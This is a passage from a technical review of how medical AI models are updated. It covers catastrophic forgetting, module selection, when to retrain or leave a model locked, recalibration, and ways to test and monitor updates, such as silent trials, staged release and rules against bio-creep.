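Separate networks also put patients at a disadvantage, because Hospital A's model doesn't learn from data added later at other hospitals. If Hospital B sees many cases of a rare tumour, patients at Hospital A don't benefit unless the developer updates Hospital A's model too. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore think that continual learning should aim to improve performance on earlier patients as well as preserve it.

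### Small updates can still cause forgetting

LoRA and adapters change few weights, but this alone does not protect old knowledge if every patient's scan passes through the changed parts. Developers sometimes choose these methods because they assume it does. If a developer keeps training the same LoRA tables on one hospital after another, or permanently adds BA to W, the update also affects results for patients from the earlier hospitals.

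In the two-weight example, sequential fine-tuning on Hospital B changed only one weight and still halved Hospital A's score, which shows how little the number of changed weights matters. LoRA limits how many independent directions the weights can move in, but the old loss can still rise steeply in those directions.

LoRA often reduces forgetting somewhat. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in pretrained language models, and linked this to the frozen original weights. But *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) notes that researchers have also seen catastrophic forgetting with LoRA. In the STABLE experiment, a network in which only a small set of added weights could change still forgot almost everything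 without further protection.

The medical results also show partial protection. In Gao and Morel's comparison, average forgetting was 36 percentage points when the whole model could change, 24.3 with LoRA and 23.7 with adapters. *MedCRP-CL* reports 9.7 points for a LoRA method designed for continual learning, and 7.1 for a method that combines many adapters.

Freezing part of a network does not guarantee that it will keep working if the parts that feed into it can still change. Saqib and colleagues' frozen output layer for the uterus, for example, became almost useless after the PET/CT training. Mamalakis and colleagues' frozen parts could fail in the same way, although the average loss in their experiment was small. Their method also leaves less of the network free to learn from each new group of patients. After four groups, it had frozen about 42% of the parts.

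### Choosing the right module for each patient

Separate modules protect patients only if the system uses the right one. In the two-weight example, if Hospital B's change stays switched on for a patient from Hospital A, the model gives that patient a score of 0.5. This is the same score as after sequential fine-tuning, even though Hospital A's weights are still intact in storage.

The choice is easy when a manufacturer installs one fixed module at each hospital. It is harder when a hospital has several scanners or when one central service reads images from many sites. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that image files record scanner details in different ways, even within one institution. Services that read scans remotely may also receive files with these details removed to protect privacy.

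A system without this information has to infer the source from the image. Kavitha and colleagues tested this on X-rays from Boston and Stanford. Their system passed each X-ray through both adapters, and a small selector network then chose the one that seemed to fit better. It chose correctly for 65.6% of the Boston X-rays and 64.7% of the Stanford ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The abstract gives the overall accuracy as 75.0%, but the counts in the paper, 3,815 correct choices out of 5,827, give 65.5%.

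The system's AUROC was 0.75 with the source unknown, about the same as with the source known. However, this score excludes the X-rays for which the selector chose the wrong adapter, about a third of the total, where the error could have made predictions worse. Both adapters were used to detect the same 14 findings, so the wrong one might still have done fairly well, but the paper does not report how well.

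Suppose a model detects disease in 90% of ill patients with the right module and 60% with the wrong one. If the system chooses the right module 65% of the time, overall sensitivity is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 60%, or 79.5%. Testing each module only on its own hospital's patients would give 90%, because those tests leave out the system's errors in choosing a module.

The selector can forget too, because it is a network that needs retraining whenever the developer adds a module. In one of Kavitha and colleagues' tests, a selector trained without stored features from the first dataset sent nearly all X-rays to the newest adapter and was right only 13.1% of the time. Rehearsing stored features raised this to 65.3%. Another comparison in the paper gives 67.8% with no stored features, so it is unclear how much rehearsal helped. Choosing the adapter with the most confident predictions worked about as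 well, at 65.5%, and needed no selector.

The results with the source known also include an unexplained loss. AUROC on the Boston X-rays fell from 0.752 to 0.740 after the network trained on the Stanford data, although the main network and the Boston adapter were both frozen. With the same weights and test images, the score should not have changed.

The growing network in Verma and colleagues' comparison also had to identify which stage a scan belonged to before naming the disease. Verma and colleagues suggest that this step can reduce the accuracy of such methods. Choosing a module is part of the diagnosis here, because a system that picks the drusen module has already ruled out diabetic swelling.

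Some systems combine several modules instead of picking one. *PICE* (2026) compares each medical image with stored summaries of earlier data, then blends the adapters that match best. Blending could make a single wrong choice less damaging, but it weakens the guarantee for earlier patients, because adding a new adapter to the blend for an old type of scan can change the result even when the old weights stay the same.

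A patient from a new hospital or an unfamiliar scanner may not fit any of the modules. If the selector must choose one anyway, the prediction may look as certain as usual. The system could instead withhold its answer, but it would first have to detect that the scan was unfamiliar. Gradual changes are even harder to handle. If a hospital's patients become slightly older each year, there is no obvious time to add a module, and the developer must either let the current one become outdated or retrain it and risk forgetting.

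## Is it safer to retrain on all the data, or not to update at all?

Neither choice is always safer. A model that is never updated cannot forget, but it can become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. Retraining on all the data removes the main cause of forgetting, but the developer needs every earlier patient's records, and the new model may still do worse for some patients than the one it replaces. Hospitals can also train separate models on their own patients' records.

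### How locked models go out of date

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from Epic's sepsis model after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame data shift. COVID-19 also causes fever, so fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that decided to switch off the alerts.

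Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. This shows how quickly a locked model can become a burden on staff, but Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

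Retraining could hardly have solved the problem in time, because Michigan had admitted its first COVID-19 patient less than four weeks earlier. Developers cannot correct some shifts until they have enough data from the new conditions (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024, *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*). Until then, a hospital can only switch the model off or use it with more caution.

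The US Veterans Health Administration uses a locked model to estimate which of more than 5 million veterans will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the model's scores for 2016 to 2020. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false positives. They found no significant change before the pandemic.

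Most of this fall in PPV happened because fewer veterans were admitted or died, not because the model had become worse at ranking patients. The share who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the threshold still flagged a tenth of all veterans. Sensitivity stayed at about 48%, and PPV would have fallen to about 14.4% even if sensitivity had not changed at all.

Intensive care records give clearer evidence of decay. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed about one more case and raised about seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

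Other locked models have continued to perform well. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, then tested them unchanged on later patients, up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports that the performance of a tool for predicting blood-culture results also remained stable for a year, although its patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data.

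### Correcting the scores without retraining

The German sepsis and delirium models did change in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients and only ten become ill, it is badly calibrated, even if it still ranks higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones.

A developer can often correct this with two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

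The log-odds are another way of expressing a probability. The developer chooses a and b so that the predicted risks match recent outcomes. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, so AUROC doesn't change. The correction leaves the network's weights unchanged, and the developer can undo it at any time.

*Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* suggests that a model may sometimes perform well enough without updates. The tool predicted which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill, and researchers tested it on 2,892 later admissions to the same six hospitals. Most performance measures fell only modestly. Positive predictive value fell more, probably because fewer patients were dying or needing ventilators.

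Recalibration can still harm earlier patients if the developer applies one correction everywhere. Suppose 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% become ill at Hospital A, but only 10% do at Hospital B. A correction based on Hospital B would halve the predicted risk for Hospital A's patients too, and some might fall below the alarm threshold. Each hospital may therefore need its own values of a and b.

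### Updating only when the data shift

A developer can also leave a model locked until its data change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using the archived records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

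The detector compared the network's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones. If they differed by more than chance would explain, the system updated the network. The detector did not need data on which patients had died, so it could respond before those outcomes were available. But it would miss some changes. If a new treatment halved the death rate but patients arrived with the same test results as before, the predictions would look the same and the system would not update.

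Triggered updates worked better than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best results came from updating every 120 days with data from the previous 60 days, so some of the advantage of triggered updates may have come from updating less often. Subasri and colleagues report that training for longer at each update caused catastrophic forgetting and overfitting. Overfitting can also make a model perform worse on earlier patients, so this result does not separate the effect of forgetting from that of overfitting.

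The paper reports that triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. That gain is implausible because the original network scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses reported. If the updated network had scored 0.87, the locked one would have scored 0.43, worse than guessing. The researchers also detected data shifts only around April 2020, not for the pandemic period as a whole. The study is therefore some evidence that updating helped, but it does not show by how much.

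Davis and colleagues warn that a statistically significant change can trigger an update that has no clinical value. Such an update still exposes patients to the risk of forgetting.

### Why full retraining avoids forgetting

Full retraining is joint training that starts from new weights. Errors on earlier patients count towards the loss throughout, so the weight updates tend to reduce them. This is why benchmarks use joint training as an upper bound on performance.

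To retrain on all the data, the developer needs permission to keep and combine the old records, and the computing required grows with each update. Suppose a hospital adds 100,000 scans a year and retrains annually. After ten rounds, full retraining has processed 5.5 million scans per pass through the data, compared with 1 million for sequential fine-tuning. The extra computing hardly matters for a small risk model but can be expensive for a large imaging or language model. Each new version also needs fresh validation, because none of its weights come from the old version and earlier test results don't guarantee how it will perform.

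Retraining a model on all the data can still make it worse for some earlier patients. In the two-weight example, Hospital C's patients have only finding 2 and are well. Training on one patient from each of the three hospitals gives weights of (1/3, 1/3). Hospital A's patients, who are ill and should score 1, then score 2/3. If Hospitals B and C each supply ten patients for every one from Hospital A, the weights become (1/12, 1/12), and Hospital A's patients score 1/6.

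This compromise between groups does not depend on the order of training, but it harms Hospital A's patients in much the same way as forgetting would. The developer can reduce the harm by giving those patients' cases more weight in the loss. A larger network could also learn that the two findings indicate disease only when they occur together, and so fit all three hospitals. But if patients with identical inputs need different answers at different hospitals, no network can fit all three unless the hospital is also an input.

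Old data can also be out of date. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) compared training on all past data with training on a recent window, usually the last four years or four months. The study used six sources, including cancer registries, intensive care records and chest X-rays, and tested each model on data from later periods. Training on the full history worked best in many cases, but the recent window was better in others.

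Converting old records to a common form may make them more useful. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which models that predict mortality became much worse when a hospital replaced its record system. The researchers recovered much of the lost performance by training on the full history and grouping equivalent measurements from the two systems under the same clinical concepts.

### Four ways to retrain a diabetes model

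*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared full retraining with three alternatives. It used four public datasets covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes who wore continuous glucose monitors. The model predicted whether a person would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week, each lasting at least three hours.

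Bilionis and colleagues divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each person in only one batch. They then compared leaving the first model unchanged with retraining it on the latest batch, on all earlier batches, or on a random subset of the earlier batches about as large as one batch. The table shows average results. The sensitivity gaps are differences in sensitivity between two groups, such as boys and girls, and the last column shows how much predictions for the same cases varied between models trained on resampled data.

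| Training data | AUROC | Sensitivity gap by sex | By age | By carer's education | By household income | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only, no update | 0.59–0.62 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Random subset of all batches | 0.64–0.65 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All batches | 0.64–0.65 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07–0.08 |

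Updating on the latest batch was hardly better than not updating at all. The random subset, which was about the same size as that batch, gave a higher AUROC, so the problem was not simply a shortage of data. Training on people from several periods seems to have helped more than training on the same number from one period. The subset also did about as well as the full data on AUROC, which suggests that a developer may not need to keep every old record.

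The averages don't fully support the paper's claim that training on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. That method had the smallest gap between the sexes, though its other three gaps were larger than those from training on the subset or the full data.

Bilionis and colleagues used logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network, so training only on recent data can harm simpler models too. Logistic regression normally reaches the same weights wherever training starts, so starting from the old model would have preserved nothing from the earlier batches.

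All the models were weak, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.65. The batches were also small, averaging about 17 to 30 people depending on the dataset. A model trained only on recent data might do much better if each batch had thousands of patients.

### When the average holds but predictions change

An update can change which patients the model gets right without changing its average performance, as the rank-based compatibility example showed. Bilionis and colleagues measured such changes by counting flips, which are predictions that differ between consecutive model versions. In their experiments, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. Frequent flips were somewhat more common among older children, girls, and children from households with lower incomes or less education. For example, 5.4% of children from lower-income households had frequent flips, compared with 3.6% of children from higher-income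 households. With only 496 participants, differences of this size could come from a few children.

Full retraining gave the most consistent predictions of the four methods, but fully retrained models could still disagree about the same patient. Bilionis and colleagues examined groups of these models that performed almost equally well, and found that two models from the same group disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions on average. A developer comparing two such models by AUROC would have had little reason to prefer either, but the choice would have determined which children received a warning.

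More accurate models can disagree on fewer cases, so the rate of disagreement would probably be lower for a good diagnostic product. Fully retraining a neural network adds further variation because it usually starts from random weights.

One possible safeguard is to withhold predictions for patients unlike those in the training data and refer those patients to a clinician. When Bilionis and colleagues tried this, the remaining predictions were generally more accurate and stable. But the model withheld predictions more often for children from households with lower incomes or less education, so these children would have received less help from it.

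### A separate model for each hospital

If each hospital has its own model, an update at one hospital cannot harm patients at another. Each hospital can also keep its records on its own computers. A local model can still forget over time, because fine-tuning it on this year's patients can make it worse for the kinds of patients it was trained on last year. However, a hospital that has kept its old records can fully retrain its model without sharing data.

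The German models are an example of this approach. A general community hospital and a hospital specialising in heart disease and diabetes each had its own models for the three conditions.

Small hospitals may not have enough cases to train their own models. Sepsis occurred in 1.5% of patients at the German community hospital. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 admissions a year would record about 75 cases, and it would need to keep some of those for testing. Staff would also have more models to maintain, since covering three conditions at seven hospitals would require 21. Davis and colleagues note that tracking changes in software and clinical guidelines takes considerable expertise, which a small hospital may lack.

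Similar hospitals could share a model. In the Toronto study, training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at those hospitals, by 0.05, but the results varied too much for this difference to mean much. One academic hospital did best when the researchers left another hospital's data out of training.

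Subasri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, which consistently made the models perform worse at academic hospitals. This loss would matter if all seven hospitals had to use the updated model, but not if the academic hospitals kept their own version.

### Which choice suits which conditions

Leaving a model locked is safest when tests on recent patients show that it still ranks them well by risk, because an update would risk new errors for little benefit. If the ranking is still good but the predicted risks are wrong, recalibration is usually a smaller change than retraining and easier to reverse. A locked model is a poor choice when its ranking has clearly worsened or when patients have a new disease.

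Full retraining is the best option when the developer can still use the old records and they still reflect current practice. If treatments or definitions have changed, training only on recent records may work better, as long as they include enough patients from every important group. Either way, the developer should compare the new version with the old one for each hospital and patient group, because even full retraining can make a model worse for a minority of patients.

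Local models suit hospitals that differ greatly from one another and have enough cases and staff to maintain them. They are also useful when privacy rules prevent hospitals from pooling records.

Continual learning is most useful when a model ranks patients less accurately than it used to, the developer can no longer use most of the old data, and no single hospital has enough cases to train its own model. Updating safely is difficult in these conditions because the developer may also lack the old cases needed to check for forgetting.

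## How can an update be tested before and after it reaches patients?

To detect forgetting, a developer needs to run the old and new versions of a model on the same cases from earlier patients. Before release, this takes little more than a stored set of labelled cases. After release, forgetting is harder to find because patients' outcomes arrive late and the model's alarms can change those outcomes.

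Testing a new version only on new data cannot reveal forgetting, however large the test, because sequential fine-tuning reduces errors on the new patients and the test includes no earlier ones. A random sample of all current patients is a better test, but it can still miss a decline in performance in a small group, such as the patients scanned on the old machine in the earlier example.

### Separating a better model from an easier test

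Developers often renew their test data when they update a model. The formulas that Burgon and colleagues give for learning, potential and retention separate the effects of the two changes. Write S(model, data) for any measure of performance, such as AUROC. Then

learning = S(new model, new data) − S(old model, new data)

potential = S(old model, old data) − S(old model, new data)

Potential is roughly how much lost performance an update could recover on the new data. Subtracting potential from learning gives the change a developer would see by testing each version only on its own data.

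The Maryland X-ray model shows how much that change can mislead. Before the update, it scored 0.835 in Maryland and 0.645 in Boston, so potential was 0.190. The update raised the Boston score to 0.883, so learning was 0.238. A developer who tested the old version in Maryland and the new one in Boston would report a rise of 0.048. None of these three measures includes the new model's score in Maryland, which fell to 0.691.

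Retention fills this gap. It is a weighted average of the new model's scores on the test data of all earlier versions:

retention = Σ weight(v) × S(new model, data from version v)

Burgon and colleagues give older data less weight because patients and medical practice change. The most recent earlier dataset starts with a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. They then scale the weights so they add up to 1.

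Suppose a model has had two updates and now has an AUROC of 0.70 on the oldest test set and 0.85 on the next. The scaled weights are 0.38 and 0.62, so retention is 0.38 × 0.70 + 0.62 × 0.85, or about 0.79. This measures only the current version's performance, so the developer also has to calculate the same average for the previous version to see whether anything was lost.

### Simulated changes in patients

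Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on archived chest X-rays, grouping patients into populations by image collection and type of X-ray equipment. They trained each network and then updated it four times, with 1,050 training patients and 300 test patients at every step. Half of the patients had the disease, so a change in its frequency could not affect the results. They repeated each experiment 25 times.

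When one population gradually replaced another, performance and retention stayed fairly stable. Potential was highest when the second population first appeared, and learning closely followed potential.

In a second experiment, the researchers froze every layer except the last after the initial training. Retention again stayed fairly stable, but learning never reached potential, and performance on current patients slowly fell. A developer who measured only retention would have thought these updates were safe, even though the model was going out of date.

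The third experiment moved through three populations in the same number of steps. Performance was best at the step with the lowest potential, which suggests that the test patients had become easier. With the third population, performance dipped slightly but retention rose, so training on harder patients had helped with earlier ones. Learning and retention both improved at this step, although the paper presents rapid change as a trade-off between them.

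These simulations are a mild test of forgetting because each step's data included some of the previous step's patients, which gave the networks a form of rehearsal.

### How discounting old data can hide a loss

Because of the discount, a serious loss on an old test set may barely lower retention. After five updates, the oldest of the five earlier test sets has only about 6% of the weight. If AUROC on that set fell by 0.15, retention would fall by less than 0.01.

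Discounting the oldest set is reasonable if it came from a scrapped scanner, but dangerous if the hospital still uses the scanner. Burgon and colleagues acknowledge that retention matters most when the device is still meant for earlier populations, and they let developers change the rate of discounting. But any discounting by age treats older data as less important, and a hospital that supplied the first training set may still be the product's largest user.

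A developer could instead weight each set by the number of current patients it represents. Gains in large groups could still offset a loss in a small one, so the safest option is to report the old and new scores for each set separately.

### How many old cases a test needs

A test set with too few ill patients can miss a substantial loss. Suppose it contains 100 ill patients and the model detects 90 of them. The 95% margin of error for sensitivity is approximately

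1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.059

or about 6 percentage points in either direction. A real fall from 90% to 85% could therefore pass as chance. With 1,000 ill patients, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

Running both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because only the patients on whom they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, among 100 ill patients, the new version misses ten whom the old one detected and detects five whom the old one missed, so sensitivity falls by 5 percentage points. If the two versions were equally sensitive, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time. With 1,000 ill patients and the same proportions, the split would be 100 to 50, which chance would almost never produce.

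If 1% of people screened have a disease, finding 1,000 ill patients means screening about 100,000 people. Developers can screen fewer people by adding extra ill patients to the test set, but they would then need to adjust the positive predictive value for the disease's real frequency.

Each hospital or patient group also needs enough cases. If 1,000 ill patients come equally from ten hospitals, the margin of error at each hospital is back to about 6 points. A developer who tests 20 groups at the 95% level should also expect about one false difference.

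Codlin and colleagues had this problem when they compared two versions of Lunit's tuberculosis software. Among women under 55 who had previously had tuberculosis, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Only three of the 54 women in this group currently had the disease, and the 95% interval for the new score ran from 0.51 to 1.00, so the fall could be a serious loss of performance or pure chance.

### Fixed test sets

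A fixed test set lets a developer compare every version of the model on the same patients. To detect forgetting, it should contain enough cases from each hospital, scanner and patient group for which the model is still used. It should also record the scanner's software version, since *The impact of updated imaging software* found that a software update could change the performance of an unchanged model.

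Moscow's health service has tested a product in clinical use this way. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers ran successive versions of the Celsus breast cancer software on the same 100 examinations. AUROC rose from 0.73 for the first version to 0.94 for the fourth. With the fifth version, AUROC fell to 0.91 and sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

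This does not show that the fifth version had forgotten anything. Only half of the examinations were abnormal, so the fall in sensitivity meant missed abnormalities in three or four more women. Specificity also rose from 0.78 to 0.93, which suggests that much of the change was a shift towards fewer false alarms and more missed cases.

The pass rule would have made a real loss easy to overlook. A version needed an AUROC of at least 0.81, and none of its main measures could be more than 10% below the manufacturer's claim. The manufacturer claimed a sensitivity of only 0.82, so the fifth version exceeded the claim despite scoring below its predecessor. Under a rule with a fixed minimum, a good model can lose much of its advantage and still pass.

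The test set also covered mammography machines from only three manufacturers, while the clinics using the software had machines from ten. The test could not have detected a loss of performance on machines from the other manufacturers.

Fixed test sets become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tests ten candidate versions and releases the one that scores best, part of that version's lead may be luck on those particular cases. Burgon and colleagues warn that reusing one dataset makes this overfitting more likely. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some cases hidden until the final test and by adding new ones over time. They must also keep test cases out of the rehearsal memory, or a model could pass by memorising them.

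### How small losses add up

Even a careful comparison usually allows a new version to be slightly worse on some measure, because no test can prove that two versions perform exactly the same. If each update may lose up to 3 points of sensitivity from the previous version, a model could lose 2 points in each of five updates and fall from 90% to 80% without exceeding the limit.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when they test each new drug only against the most recent one and accept it if it is not much worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem in medical AI. There, an update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

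In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so two updates in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved at first and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table shows average sensitivity at the end, and specificity was almost the same.

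| Rule for accepting updates | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve and decline in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Accept every update | no better than guessing | 0.711 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every accepted version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented that loss, but in the second simulation it let the model lose most of its gains since that version. Comparing with every accepted version worked well in both simulations.

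The last rule in the table also limits errors from repeated testing, because a developer who tests enough bad updates will eventually accept one by chance. The rule sets a budget for the expected number of bad approvals within a certain period. Each test uses some of the budget, and the developer gets that part back once the test is far enough in the past. A new version must pass a comparison with the oldest accepted version first, then with each later one, and testing stops at the first failure.

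Feng and colleagues also proposed a more flexible rule, which restores some of the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. It gave nearly the same results in these two simulations.

Stricter rules for accepting updates delay good ones. When the simulated developer kept retraining a model on a growing dataset, sensitivity averaged 0.825 over the whole period under the strict rule and 0.922 when every update was accepted. By the end, sensitivity was about 0.95 in both cases. Patients could miss the benefits of a better model during the delay, but a developer cannot know in advance that every update will be an improvement.

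The rules also assume that patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the models kept changing, the model updated under the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model left unchanged. Some updates had passed because they happened to look better when tested.

These rules cannot detect forgetting if the developer tests only the model's average performance on current patients. To protect earlier patients, the developer would have to apply the limits to each hospital or group separately, which requires many more cases. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic rules with a thorough expert review every couple of years. The review could compare the current model with the best earlier version for each group.

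### Running a new version silently

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on current patients but hides its results from the clinicians treating them. This can uncover problems that tests on archived data miss, without affecting anyone's care.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model at a Toronto children's hospital that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out cases from the original dataset but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it labelled every kidney as needing surgery.

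The main cause of the low AUROC was the image format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised AUROC to about 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and more often had a blocked right kidney, but adjusting for age and side raised AUROC only to 0.51. The model's weights had not changed, so this was data shift, not forgetting. The case also shows why testers should repeat their checks after changes to the surrounding software. Moscow's testers did not rerun the 100 examinations after corrections to the code.

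Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on the original and silent-trial data together. In a second silent trial, its AUROC was about 0.91. They do not report testing the retrained model on the original held-out cases, so it is unclear whether it had become worse for those patients. Training on both datasets makes a large drop in performance unlikely, but ruling one out would require testing the model on those cases.

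Before switching to an update, a hospital can run the new version silently while clinicians continue to use the old one. Both versions assess the same patients, including any who still attend from groups the model learned from earlier. Cases on which the versions disagree are the most useful to review. A radiologist could look at every scan that only the old version flagged, since these might show diseases the new version can no longer detect. Rare groups remain a problem because a trial of a few weeks may include no patients from them.

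Silent trials vary greatly in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians found in the same setting. Members of the review team are now preparing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

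### Staged release and rollback

After a silent trial, a manufacturer can release the new version to a few hospitals before the rest. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes the start of such a process in Britain's National Health Service. Staff first ran the software silently, then used the results to choose its settings and prepare safety documents.

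A staged release can miss forgetting if the update goes first to hospitals that supplied the new training data, because it will probably do well there. The early group should include hospitals whose patients were rare or absent in that data, since forgetting is most likely to affect those patients.

A staged release can quickly expose a total failure, such as a model that flags every patient, but it takes much longer to expose a moderate drop in performance. A hospital that sees two ill patients a week would need about a year to see 100, and the margin of error would still be about 6 percentage points.

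If problems appear, the hospital can return to the previous version. It needs to restore the old alarm threshold and image-processing steps along with the old weights, since a mismatch could cause new errors. Rollback alone cannot help patients whose disease the new version has already missed, but the hospital could run the old version on scans the new version cleared and review any it flags.

If the update worsens results on only one scanner, the hospital could keep the old version for that scanner and use the new one elsewhere, provided the system can reliably identify which scanner produced each scan.

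These safeguards make sense, but researchers have tested them less than the training methods. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the software version, running updates silently, resetting thresholds and preparing for rollback in tuberculosis screening, but reports that nobody has validated these steps as a complete protocol. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a broader review, found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

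### Why watching the inputs is not enough

Some monitoring systems can raise a warning early because they look for changes in patients' data without using their outcomes. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, applied such a method to the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The method separated the records into two periods, before and after the hospital adopted a new diagnosis coding system. Models that predicted deaths in hospital tended to do worse across this boundary.

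This kind of method can detect data shift but not forgetting. An update can make a model worse at reading scans from an old machine without any change in the patients or their scans, so a detector that uses only those scans would give the same result before and after the update.

Monitoring the model's outputs is somewhat better, because an alarm based on outputs, like the Toronto shift detector, might go off if an update suddenly raised or lowered most patients' scores. It would not show whether the new scores were more accurate. It would also not go off if an update gave high scores to the wrong patients but left the overall distribution of scores unchanged.

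### Outcomes that come late or never

A monitoring system can measure accuracy only if it has data on which patients were really ill. A prediction of death within two weeks can be checked soon, but cancer may take years to become apparent. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer whose developers check its results against diagnoses made over the following 30 months. A manufacturer could release several more versions in that time.

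Some outcomes are never recorded. If a clinic tests for tuberculosis only when the software flags an X-ray, nobody will learn about most of the cases it misses. A version that has forgotten how to recognise some kinds of tuberculosis could appear more efficient, because it would send fewer people for testing. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing everyone during validation, or testing a random sample of the people the software clears and adjusting the results to represent the whole group.

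Small samples limit this kind of monitoring too. In Moscow, an expert reviewed 80 randomly chosen mammograms a month during 2022. Only about three of the 80 would have had findings that strongly suggested cancer, based on the rates in the full set of reviewed examinations. That is too few to show a moderate fall in sensitivity. The review score dropped in the 15th and 16th months of monitoring. Vasilev and colleagues attribute this to a change of reviewer, but the manufacturer had also installed a new version in the 15th month. The new version did better on the 100 fixed examinations, which is evidence against a general loss of performance, but the monthly scores alone cannot show whether the reviewer or the new version caused the drop.

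### Outcomes that treatment has changed

A model can also affect the outcomes used to judge it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when clinicians preventively treat patients whom a model flags as high-risk. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would become ill without treatment. If treatment prevents half of those illnesses, only 30 become ill, and the model's positive predictive value appears to be 30% instead of 60%.

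Looking only at untreated patients does not solve the problem, because they are mostly people the model rated low-risk. The more clinicians trust the model, the fewer untreated high-risk patients remain for comparison. The researchers used simulations to examine how excessive trust could delay the discovery that a model had worsened.

This can make a silent trial of an update misleading. Suppose the old version correctly warns that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, and prompt treatment prevents it. The new version, running silently, gives the same patient a low risk. The records show no sepsis, so the new version appears right and the old one wrong. If this happens often, an update that has made the model worse at predicting sepsis could score better than the version it would replace.

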